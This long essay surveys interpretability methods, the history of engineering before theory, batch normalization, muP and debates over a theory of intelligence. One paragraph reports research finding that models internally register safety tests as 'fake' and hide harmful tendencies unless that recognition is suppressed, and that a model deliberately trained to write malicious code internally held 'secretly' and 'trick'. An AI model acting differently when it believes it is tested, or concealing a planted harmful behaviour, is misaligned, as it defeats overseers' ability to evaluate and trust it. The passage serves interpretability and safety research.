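"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its diagrams gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and even in those they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate also depends on which prompts they chose and what they found satisfying, so it doesn't mean that they can explain a quarter of what the model does.

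The diagrams also describe the substitute, not the model itself. A substitute that gives the right answers may take different steps, for example by going straight from Dallas to Austin when the original goes through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues therefore check the diagrams by changing the original model, and they give most weight to how its answers change. This is a strong test of the steps in a diagram, but it can't reveal steps the diagram leaves out.

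### Words the model doesn't say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic developed a simpler method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to output, even if it never does.

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, h. After the last layer, a fixed table W turns the final list into a score for each token that could come next. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in h at layer ℓ would affect the final lists for that token and later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

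J = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

Leaving aside a rescaling step, the scores WJh_ℓ then show which words the activity at that layer generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The method averages over many texts because a single text would mostly show what the activity does in that context.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activity for "spider" with that for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. When a model computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top-scoring word was first 21, then 42, then 49.

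Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions changed the answer as expected in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on two larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect at an earlier stage of processing than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model does use the intermediate step. If the swap worked only because the activity for "spider" already contained some of the activity for "8", it would have changed the answer directly, and the two effects should have appeared at the same stage.

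The method did less well on a broader test. If the activity for "France" represents the country in general, replacing it with the activity for "China" should change the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the size of the change. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

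The part of the model's internal activity that Gurnee and colleagues can put into words never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in that activity. But it may still matter a great deal, just as the carry wires in the adding circuit matter more than their number suggests.

To test this, the researchers took the model's representation of an unspoken intermediate step, such as China, and split it into the part they could put into words and the rest. Swapping the first part for another country's changed the answers to 61% of 90 two-step questions. Swapping the rest, which contained most of the variation, changed only 28% of the answers, and this fell to 6% when they kept this swap from affecting the first part.

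Other abilities hardly depend on these words. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal activity. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the strongest words across many layers reduced its accuracy on two-step questions to almost nothing, but barely affected its ability to judge whether a text was positive or negative.

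The method can also help with models that behave differently during tests. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the model's internal activity but not in its answer. When the researchers suppressed this apparent recognition of a test, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that had otherwise stayed hidden. The researchers also found "secretly" and "trick" in the internal activity of a model that others had deliberately trained to write malicious code.

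The method still has many gaps. It only finds concepts whose name is a single token, and it lists words without showing how they are related. If the list contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader has to guess the connection. Some lists make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know what determines which words get onto the list.

They compare their findings with a theory of which information people can consciously access, but take no position on whether a model experiences anything. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind that theory, say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they had several exchanges with Jack Lindsey before publication, and that the paper changed partly because of their questions. This is more scrutiny than most papers get, but replication by other laboratories would be better evidence. Outsiders can't examine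 Claude's weights, but they can use the method on models with public weights.

### Is a complete explanation the right aim?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how well a finished system can be understood. Lindsey and colleagues aim to reverse engineer language models. They compare their tools to early microscopes, which let biologists describe cells long before they could explain them. On this view, gaps in understanding remain because the tools are new, and better tools and more automation should close them. Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan that would reveal most of a model's problems.

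Others think a full explanation is the wrong aim for systems of this size. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone could describe such a network briefly, because so much of what it has learned is miscellaneous. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2025 that researchers should study large-scale patterns in a model's activity instead of building an explanation from its smallest parts. Nanda, who by then led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also said in 2025 that he had largely given up on fully reverse engineering large models, though he still thought partial understanding was useful. His change of mind carries some weight because his own work on addition is one of the best examples of a full explanation.

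The success with modular addition doesn't show that language models can be explained as simply. Nanda and colleagues could replace 226,000 weights with five frequencies and some trigonometry because the task follows one short rule. A language model also has to store facts, such as the capital of Texas, and no rule will generate them all.

But researchers can explain how a model uses facts without listing them, which weakens this argument. Similarly, it is easy to explain how to look up a number in a phone book, even though nobody can summarise the book. If a model usually finds a state's capital by first identifying the state, that short explanation covers many facts. Lindsey and colleagues' swap from Texas to California is some evidence that a model works this way.

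The greater difficulty is that a model may have many ways of doing the same thing. Even in the Dallas example, a shortcut operated alongside the two steps. If thousands of small influences contribute to most answers, any diagram simple enough for a person to follow will leave out much of what matters. Nobody yet knows how common this is, since the published examples are mostly ones where the tools worked.

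How much this matters depends on the purpose. A partial explanation can be enough to find a fault or to show that a model takes a particular step. Suppose a model has four faults, and the tools have an independent one in four chance of revealing each. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%, but the chance of finding all four is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%.

It therefore seems reasonable to use these tools to look for problems, but not to conclude that a model is safe because they found none. Gurnee and colleagues take the same view of their own method. They warn that if training has made a harmful behaviour automatic enough, the model might carry it out without any of the words that would reveal it, just as it kept writing Spanish after they had swapped the word "Spanish" for "French".

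## Machines and computing methods that came before their theories

Interpretability researchers usually explain trained networks one at a time. A general theory of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) would explain why training works and what it tends to produce. Nobody has such a theory yet, and in December 2017 two well-known researchers argued in public about how much that matters.

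### The alchemy dispute

Synced (2017) reports that Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told an audience at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, that machine learning had "become alchemy". He was accepting an award for a paper he and Ben Recht had written ten years earlier. He meant that machine learning worked up to a point, as alchemy had. Alchemists found useful ways to make glass and dye cloth, but they also tried to turn other metals into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services, but not for systems that affect people's health care.

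Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that inventions have almost always come before their theories: the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take on complicated ones only once they have practical importance.

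LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. He said it had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years, although they worked, because no one could prove that training would converge on a good solution. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else. He thought Rahimi should work on the theory if he was unhappy with it.

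In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important because they fix immediate problems and speed up progress. He said the problem had more to do with teaching than with theory. People like LeCun had built good intuitions by running huge numbers of experiments, but newcomers saw only whole systems that worked as if by magic. He wanted the experts to provide simple experiments and theorems that others could learn from. He had given his talk to ask for help, because he and a small group had found it hard to make progress alone.

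Rahimi and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by rigor they mainly meant better experiments, not more mathematics. They thought "because it worked" should be a justification of last resort, but they were not asking anyone to slow down.

They also corrected one of the talk's examples, in which a small change in how software rounded numbers had ruined a network's training. The network used Adam, a popular training method that adjusts the size of each step using a running average of past gradients. One of its settings, β, is normally 0.999, and at step t the method divides by 1 − βᵗ. The new software had rounded β up to 1, so the method divided by zero. This was an ordinary bug, not a mystery of deep learning. But a colleague had to track it down, which gives some support to Rahimi's view that people should check why things happen.

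LeCun's history is a good argument against banning methods that lack a theory, but Rahimi didn't want to ban them. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* agrees with LeCun about practical goals, but points out that someone who wants understanding can sensibly start with what is easiest to study and work outwards.

### What was missing?

Separating three meanings of "theory" makes LeCun's history easier to check. Background science is general knowledge of the materials and forces a machine depends on, such as the fact that the atmosphere exerts pressure. A measured regularity is a formula or table, based on measurements, that predicts what will happen in similar cases without explaining why. One example is the rule relating an anaesthetic's strength to how well it dissolves in oil. A full explanation derives the machine's behaviour from background science and shows what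 limits its performance.

### Steam engines

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine that pumped water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston into the resulting vacuum. The engine depended on the seventeenth-century discovery that air has weight and exerts pressure. Denis Papin had tried condensing steam under a piston in 1690.

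James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, was repairing a model of this engine in the winter of 1763–64 when he noticed how much steam it wasted. The spray cooled the cylinder at every stroke, and much of the next steam went into reheating it. He found by experiment that steam could heat about six times its own weight of cold water to the boiling point. In modern units, a gram of steam releases about 540 calories when it condenses, and heating a gram of water from 10°C to 100°C takes 90, so a gram of steam can heat about 540/90 = 6 grams of water. Joseph Black, a chemist at the same university, had recently discovered this "latent heat" and explained it to him. In 1765 Watt had the idea of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. He patented it in 1769.

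Other engineers made progress by careful measurement. Around 1770, John Smeaton varied the parts of a small experimental engine one at a time and used the results to nearly double the work that Newcomen engines got from their coal. From 1811, mine engineers in Cornwall published monthly figures for the work each engine did per bushel of coal. The average had more than tripled by the 1840s.

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could possibly get from heat. His answer was that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In its later form, the greatest possible share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

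1 − T_cold/T_hot

where both temperatures are in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or about 16%. If higher pressure raises the steam's temperature to 180°C, the limit is about 31%. Real engines did much worse than this, but the formula shows why high-pressure steam was worth the trouble.

Carnot wrongly thought of heat as a fluid that an engine doesn't use up, and few people read him at first. James Joule showed in the 1840s that work and heat can be converted into each other. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, reconciled this with Carnot's result in 1850 and 1851. The full explanation came about 85 years after Watt's idea.

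LeCun is therefore right about steam, but Watt had useful background science and ran the sort of simple experiments Rahimi asked for. The theory was also useful later. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's ideas when he designed his engine in the 1890s, although he had to depart from them to make it work.

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) draws a different lesson from this history, that people needed a scientific understanding of steam engines to prevent disasters. Boiler explosions killed many people, and in the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia investigated the causes with federal funding. Its researchers ruled out a popular theory that hot boilers split water and released explosive hydrogen, and they measured how heat affects the strength of boiler plates. In 1852 Congress passed a law with stricter inspections and pressure limits, and deaths on steamboats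 fell. This supports Hoogland's view if measurements count as scientific understanding, but thermodynamics contributed little to these safety improvements.

### Wings

Aircraft designers had plenty of background science. Leonhard Euler had published equations for the flow of an ideal fluid in the 1750s, and by 1845 physicists had added friction. But no one could use these equations to calculate the lift of a wing. A rule that later writers derived from Newton's work made lift proportional to the square of the sine of the wing's angle. For a long flat wing tilted by 5°, it gives about 1/36 of the lift that modern theory gives, so anyone who trusted it would have thought flying nearly hopeless.

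Aviation pioneers relied on measurements instead. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal published tables of the lift of curved wings in 1889 and made about 2,000 glides before he died in a crash in 1896. Wilbur and Orville Wright used his tables to design their early gliders, with the formula

L = kSV²C

Here L is the lift in pounds, S the wing's area in square feet, V the speed in miles an hour, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle and is taken from the tables. The constant k describes how hard moving air pushes on a surface. The usual value, 0.005, came from a table Smeaton published in 1759.

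The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They worked out from their own tests that k, the air pressure coefficient in the lift equation, should be about 0.0033 instead of the accepted 0.005. For a wing of 300 square feet at 25 miles an hour, with a lift coefficient of 0.5, the old value gives 469 pounds of lift and the new one 309. This explained part of the shortfall, but they had also applied Lilienthal's figures to a wing of a different shape.

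That autumn they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan, and compared the lift and drag of many small model wings. They found, for example, that long, narrow wings work better than short, broad ones. Their 1902 glider flew about as well as they had calculated. They then treated a propeller as a wing that moves in a circle, so they could design it from the same measurements. In December 1903 they made their first powered flights.

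The theory of lift was already developing, though the Wrights didn't use it. In 1902 the German mathematician Martin Kutta, who knew of Lilienthal's gliders, calculated the lift of a curved wing. Nikolai Joukowski in Moscow published a general formula in 1906. The lift on each metre of a very long wing is ρVΓ, where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed and Γ the circulation, which measures how much faster the air moves over the top than underneath. Ludwig Prandtl's group in Göttingen extended the theory to wings of ordinary length by about 1918. Designers could then calculate much of what the Wrights had to measure.

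The airplane came only about 15 years before a usable theory of lift, and the Wrights succeeded partly because they replaced bad measurements with good ones.

LeCun's other examples are less convincing. Johannes Kepler published an explanation of the telescope in 1611, about three years after its invention. Radio did precede information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves in the 1860s, before anyone had produced them on purpose. Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer. Full explanations often come after an invention, but inventors usually have some relevant science to work from.

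### Does AI have less science to build on?

One objection to LeCun's comparison is that Watt knew about air pressure and the Wrights knew Newton's laws, and both could rely on those principles staying the same. If AI has no comparable science, the success of earlier engineers is weaker evidence that AI researchers will succeed.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nothing about the training process is hidden. Researchers know the rule that changes the weights, because they wrote it, and they can record every weight at every step. In this respect they are much better off than James Watt, who couldn't see what heat was doing inside the cylinder of his steam engine.

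But what a network learns also depends on its data, and the objection is stronger here. Water boils at the same temperature in every engine at the same pressure. No one has an equally settled account of the regularities in photographs, or in sentences, that let a network learn from some of them and then handle new ones. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of data is missing.

| | Background science | Measured regularities | Full explanation |
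|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's engine, 1769 | Air pressure and latent heat, but a wrong idea of heat | Few at first, many more by the 1840s | Missing until about 1850 |
| The Wrights' airplane, 1903 | Mechanics and the equations of fluid flow | Partly wrong until the Wrights' own tests | Begun in 1902, usable by about 1918 |
| Deep learning, 2026 | Complete for the training rule, poor for the data | Many | Missing except in simple cases |

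Earlier engineers also had to work with wrong theories, such as the theory that heat is a fluid and the rule for lift derived from Newton's work. They coped by taking measurements. AI researchers can do that too, but only if they test popular explanations instead of just repeating them.

### Batch normalization

Rahimi's main example of an untested explanation was batch normalization, a method that Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google had introduced in 2015. During training, a network usually processes its examples in small groups called batches. For each unit, the method takes the unit's values x for all the examples in a batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

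x̂ = (x − μ)/σ

In practice, it first adds a tiny number to σ² to avoid dividing by zero. The network then computes gx̂ + h, where g and h are trained along with the weights.

Suppose a unit's values for four pictures are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is about 2.24, so normalizing them gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These normalized values stay the same if a change in an earlier layer raises all four original values by 10 or doubles them.

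With batch normalization, one of Ioffe and Szegedy's image networks reached the same accuracy as before in a fourteenth of the training steps. The method soon became standard in image networks.

They explained batch normalization's success by what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer learns from the outputs of the layer before it, which keep changing because that layer is learning too. Batch normalization keeps the mean and spread of those outputs steady, so the later layer can learn more easily. Many people repeated this plausible explanation, but Rahimi complained that nobody had shown it to be true. In the addendum, he and Recht added a sentence he had left out because he panicked on stage, that the method "works amazingly well in practice".

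Less than six months after the talk, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested the explanation by training three versions of an image network. One had no batch normalization, one had it, and one had it with random noise added straight after. The noise shifted and stretched each unit's values differently at every training step, which brought back the instability that batch normalization was supposed to remove. The noisy network's values were less stable than those of the network without batch normalization, but it still trained faster than that network and almost as fast as the one with batch normalization alone.

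So batch normalization can't work mainly by keeping these values stable. Santurkar and colleagues also defined the shift another way, as how much each layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers are updated, and found that batch normalization often didn't reduce it.

They suggested instead that the method makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change. Each training step is based on the slope at the network's current position, so a large step can increase the error if the slope changes abruptly a short distance away. They found that the slope was a more reliable guide with batch normalization, so larger steps were safe.

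Researchers now think that batch normalization has several effects. One is that the overall size of a unit's weights no longer affects x̂, because doubling all the weights also doubles x, μ and σ. A step of a given size therefore changes what the unit does less when its weights are large, which helps to prevent steps that are too big. Calculating μ and σ from a random batch also adds a little noise, which can help the network perform better on new examples.

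In 2020, Soham De and Samuel Smith studied very deep networks in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, and found that batch normalization also makes these corrections small at the start of training. They removed it and instead multiplied each correction by a number that starts at zero and changes during training. They could then train very deep networks, although batch normalization still helped in other ways, such as by allowing larger steps. This was a good test of their explanation because the substitute did only what they thought mattered.

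In 2021 Andrew Brock and colleagues at DeepMind trained image networks without batch normalization that were about as accurate as the best ones with it. Language models mostly use related kinds of normalization that don't depend on the batch. In 2025 a team that included LeCun showed that many of these networks do just as well when a simple S-shaped function replaces normalization.

Engineers benefited from batch normalization for years while many of them believed a wrong explanation of why it worked, which supports LeCun's view. But they learned to do without it partly by working out what it did, through the kind of experiments Rahimi wanted.

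### The state of theory in 2026

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is now emerging. They call it "learning mechanics", because they expect it to resemble the branches of physics that describe how things move. It would predict averages and overall trends in training, much as physicists predict a gas's pressure without following each molecule. They give five kinds of evidence:

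1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, if the function f in every unit just passes its input on, the network can compute only weighted sums, but its training still resembles that of real networks. In many cases it learns the strongest patterns in the data first.
2. Very large networks become simpler to describe if one treats them as infinitely wide, meaning that each layer has infinitely many units. Depending on the scale of the network's outputs, its inner representations then either hardly change during training or adapt to the data.
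3. Some overall measurements follow simple laws, including the scaling laws that relate a network's error to its size, data and computing power.
4. Researchers can explain the effects of some training settings separately from the rest of the training process.
5. Different networks often end up with similar properties. Image generators with different layouts, for instance, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. But Simon and colleagues admit that how similar networks look inside depends on how one measures it.

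One of the laws in the third group concerns the step size η. Near the bottom of a valley, the error is roughly E = ½λw², where w is the distance from the bottom and λ measures how sharply the valley curves. The slope is λw, so a training step changes w to

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

If η = 0.1 and λ = 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so the network overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. If λ = 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5 and moves the network further away. The network gets closer to the bottom when λ is below 2/η, which here is 20, and further away when λ is above it.

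When researchers train typical networks on all the data at once, the sharpest curvature usually rises to about the stability limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays close to it. Theorists can largely explain why it stops there. Above the limit, training steps overshoot, which pushes the network towards flatter regions. They can't yet explain why the curvature rises to the limit in realistic networks.

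Europa Press' *Investigadores de Harvard tratan de desentrañar la caja negra de las IA* quotes Alexander Atanasov, one of Simon's co-authors, comparing such laws with the regularities in planetary motion that were known before Newton's theory of gravity. The comparison seems to fit most of the third group, since the laws are measured regularities and some have partial explanations.

### Tuning a small network to train a large one

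The most useful result is about choosing the learning rate, another name for the step size η. Training takes too long if the learning rate is too small and fails if it is too large. Engineers usually find a good value by trying several, but for the largest models even one extra trial can be too expensive. They would like to find the value on a small network and use it for a large one. With the usual setup this doesn't work well, because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider.

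A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a unit multiplies each of its n inputs, all about 1 in size, by a random weight about 1/√n in size, then adds up the products. About half of the products are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √n × 1/√n = 1, however wide the network is.

Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes don't cancel. With a method like Adam, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η, per step. If the changes to all n inputs' weights push the total in the same direction, it moves by about nη. With η = 0.001, the total moves by 0.256 for 256 inputs, which is moderate, and by about 8.2 for 8,192 inputs, which is far more than the original total of about 1. The larger network is 32 times as wide, so if engineers divide its learning rate by 32, the change is 0.256 again.

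Greg Yang and colleagues worked out such rules for each part of a network, in a scheme called the maximal update parameterization, or μP. They write the learning rate as

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

where the theory gives the exponent c for each kind of layer and engineers tune only η₀. In the example, c is −1. The scheme also shrinks the network's output more than usual as the width grows, so that the earlier layers have to learn something.

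The theory also covers the alternatives to μP, so it is more than a rule of thumb. As a network becomes infinitely wide, any way of scaling its settings that lets it train without becoming unstable either keeps its inner representations frozen or lets them keep learning. Since most tasks require them to learn, this points to μP.

Yang and colleagues tested the scheme in 2022 on transformers of different widths. With the usual setup, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider, but with μP it stayed nearly constant. They also tuned a language model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published version of GPT-3 of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the training.

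This is a success for theory, but the explanation is incomplete. The mathematics describes infinitely wide networks, and the method only helps if the best settings stop changing at widths people actually use. Simon and colleagues say the theory doesn't fully explain why this happens so soon as width increases, though later work suggests that a few properties of the network quickly stop changing and largely determine the best settings.

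### Will the theory be useful?

Though optimistic, Simon and colleagues admit that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". People discovered most training methods by trial and error. More than eight years after Rahimi's talk, Simon and colleagues still consider training and using large models more alchemy than science.

One objection they answer is that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding it. They reply that successful deep learning is fairly new, that there is now far more to measure, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. A recent result gives some support to both sides. Primorski dnevnik's *Prišli do prelomnega odkritja o tem, kako se UI uči* reports that a team led by Jean Barbier in Trieste has worked out how much data one type of deep network needs. Team member Rudy Skerk says this came after almost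 40 years of research in the field.

Another objection is that theorists study networks much simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues expect the full theory to take a long time but say partial theories can already help, as μP does.

Others object that a model's behaviour is what matters, and that a theory of weights and gradients may never explain it. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers need several levels of description. Their theory would be the physics of deep learning, interpretability its biology, and the study of models' behaviour its psychology. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun makes a similar point about science in general, saying it would be completely impractical to describe a conversation between two people with quantum field theory instead of psychology. But if researchers do need several levels, a good theory of training may leave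 many questions about behaviour unanswered, just as physics doesn't replace psychology.

Some people think that AI will work out the theory before humans do. Simon and colleagues expect people and AI to make the main advances together. They also argue that people will need a theory they can follow to oversee AI. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical review, finds this their weakest answer, largely because its author doubts that current theory is very useful.

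The reviewer accepts that there will probably be some theory, but doubts that it will be broad or useful. Theorists have mostly explained things that people already knew from experiments, and engineers told the reviewer that this theory had not helped them with language models. The reviewer considers μP the notable exception, but says engineers could also have found it by experiment or with a simple toy model. The rough calculation above supports this, although it doesn't show that the alternatives fail.

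It also points out that learning mechanics doesn't try to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, so inspectors couldn't use it to check a model for hidden faults. Simon and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They hope interpretability researchers will do that job with help from the theory, although their paper's title suggests that the theory itself does more.

In a discussion of the review, one commenter argued that because such sophisticated theory has failed to explain language models, researchers should study the data instead. The reviewer replied that the learner matters as well as the data, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, and asked why a theory of data would be any more useful in practice.

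*Thoughts on learning mechanics* is more hopeful, though its author works in the field and admits to being biased. The author's main reason is that physicists had to discover the basic laws of nature, while AI researchers already know the basic rule of training and have the difficult task of working out its consequences. One test would be to calculate the exponents in the scaling laws from the data, architecture and training method instead of measuring them. Simon and colleagues say no one can yet do this reliably for realistic networks.

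## Must advanced AI wait for a theory of intelligence?

Even a complete theory of how networks train might not explain what intelligence is or how a system comes to have it. Some sceptics think AI can't get much further until someone explains that. Their theory-first argument has two premises:

1. There is no theory of intelligence.
2. Nobody can build something so complex without a theory of it.

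The sceptics conclude that advanced AI, here meaning systems that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, is not near. This conclusion also requires that a theory of intelligence is a long way off, and the sceptics disagree about that.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published an article disputing the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity" around 2045, when machines would outrun human abilities so quickly that nobody could foresee what came next. Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers are no use without smarter software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they saw three ways to get that software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch.

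They thought a "complexity brake" would slow the science, because each discovery about the brain reveals more variation to explain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more". They also expected that building AI from scratch would need new theories of its own. They did not rule out a singularity, but they expected it to be "a very long time coming", in a passage reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*.

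The physicist David Deutsch argued in his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012) that AI needs a breakthrough in philosophy that explains how people create new explanations. He thinks AI must be possible, because the laws of physics allow a universal computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain. But without that breakthrough, he argued, nobody can say which programs would be able to create explanations. He compared hoping that this ability will simply emerge to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough. Deutsch also thought we might lack only a single idea. On his view, advanced AI has to wait for that idea, which could come as soon as next year or might never come.

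The roboticist Rodney Brooks emphasises that nobody knows how far away advanced AI is. We can tell that we have made progress without knowing how much remains to be done. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but it doesn't show that advanced AI is far away. We therefore can't know whether Brooks was right when he wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years.

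Within days of Allen and Greaves's article, Cannon (2011) objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that the singularity does not require understanding, because people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. But nobody can yet faithfully simulate even a worm with 302 neurons. Training is another way to build something without understanding it, and it has been far more successful.

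### Evolution had no theory

Natural selection is the obvious counterexample to the claim that something so complex requires a theory. It produced human intelligence without understanding anything.

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, but that is a poor guide to how long engineers need, because training is a much more efficient search. Thompson's evolved circuit took 250,000 trials just to tell two tones apart. Testing a billion weights one at a time to find out whether to raise or lower each would take about a billion tests. The usual training procedure calculates this for all the weights at once, using roughly as much computation as running the network three times.

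Evolution shows that intelligence can arise without a theory, but it is weak evidence of how easy or likely that is. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but human-level intelligence seems to have evolved only once. There is also a selection effect, because everyone who wonders about such intelligence lives on a planet where it arose, whether that happens on one planet in ten or one in a trillion.

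### Engines and bird muscle

In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the brain's complexity and mystery are almost no evidence that advanced AI will be hard to build. Selection produces intricate designs even where a simple one would do, as with Thompson's circuit. The brain would therefore be hard to understand whether or not engineers could match its abilities with a simpler design.

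Suppose someone thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to build. This person also assumes that the brain is certain to look complicated if AI is hard, and has a 95% chance of looking complicated if AI is easy. Seeing that the brain looks complicated should then raise their probability that AI is hard from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.95), or about 51%.

Kokotajlo's main example is flight. He argues that the decade in which people first flew depended mostly on the power-to-weight ratio of engines, although a sceptic around 1900 could have correctly pointed out that nobody understood how birds soar for hours without flapping or how they steer so well. The Wrights' engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 82 kilograms, or roughly 110 watts per kilogram, similar to the flight muscles of birds.

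More power also makes the design problem easier. The power needed for level flight is

P = Wv/r

where W is the aircraft's weight, v its speed and r the ratio of its lift to its drag. At the same weight and speed, a machine with twice the power can therefore fly with a value of r half as large. Kokotajlo thinks larger networks and longer training help AI researchers in the same way, by making it easier to find a design that works.

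But a good engine was not enough. Samuel Langley's airplane had an engine with roughly four times the power-to-weight ratio of the Wrights', and it fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903. Kokotajlo accepts that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but denies that they determined the decade in which it happened.

It is also easier to identify the key variable in hindsight. Kokotajlo guessed that the power-to-weight ratio was decisive before he collected the data on engines, but he already knew when the Wrights had flown. In nuclear fusion, knowing the key variables and having a good theory have not yet been enough to produce a power station. Physicists have known since the 1950s that a reactor depends mainly on the fuel's temperature, its density and how long it holds its heat.

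Kokotajlo considered whether the important threshold for AI is a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. A brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second would do about 10²⁴ in thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds). According to outside estimates, GPT-4's training had used about twenty times that many by 2023, and the model still couldn't do most people's jobs. This is a weak test of the threshold, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of thousands and GPT-4 probably had far fewer weights than the brain has synapses. Kokotajlo called the example of flight only weak evidence for this threshold.

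His criticism of the sceptics doesn't depend on the threshold being right. He says they need to name something brains have, show that advanced AI needs it too, and show that engineers won't find it soon. One candidate is the ability to learn from little data. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Llama 3.1, the language model behind Centaur, learned from about 100,000 times as many. Researchers have not explained this difference, but they got language models to write fluently by giving them more text. More data may not solve every such problem, especially in fields where data is scarce, but the sceptics still have to show that advanced AI needs the missing ability, not only that nobody can explain it.

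### Simple learning procedures

Steven Byrnes, whose 2020 essay drew on Thompson's circuit, gives another example of an obscure mechanism with a simple function. A small group of neurons in crabs and lobsters produces the rhythm that drives the stomach. Their interactions are so intricate that biologists still haven't fully explained them after decades of study, but any programmer can produce a rhythm with a line of code.

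Byrnes argues that the same applies to intelligence, because people learn most of what they know. An engineer who wants a machine that can learn chess, French and plumbing needs to write only the learning procedure, not the content of each subject. He thinks the neocortex, the brain's large folded outer layer, runs a fairly uniform learning procedure, and that researchers could imitate it without knowing what every neuron does.

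The size of the human genome is some evidence that a learning procedure can be much simpler than what it learns. The genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it holds about 6 billion bits. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, or more than 16,000 for every bit. The genome therefore can't list the strength of each connection, and much of the detail has to come from general rules of growth and from experience. Similarly, fewer than 100 lines of code can train an artificial network with millions of weights.

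But a short procedure can still be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess. Byrnes admits he has only a "gut feeling" that researchers already roughly understand the brain's procedure, and he acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. Developers have since made most of their progress with methods that don't copy the neocortex closely. This supports the general point about learning procedures, but it is little evidence of whether Byrnes is right about the neocortex.

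### A theorem about learning

Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that learning won't work either. This is their main reason for rejecting makeism, and if the proof is correct, it also rules out the most promising way to build advanced AI without a theory of intelligence. Their argument isn't quite theory-first, though, because they don't expect a theory to make building a mind feasible.

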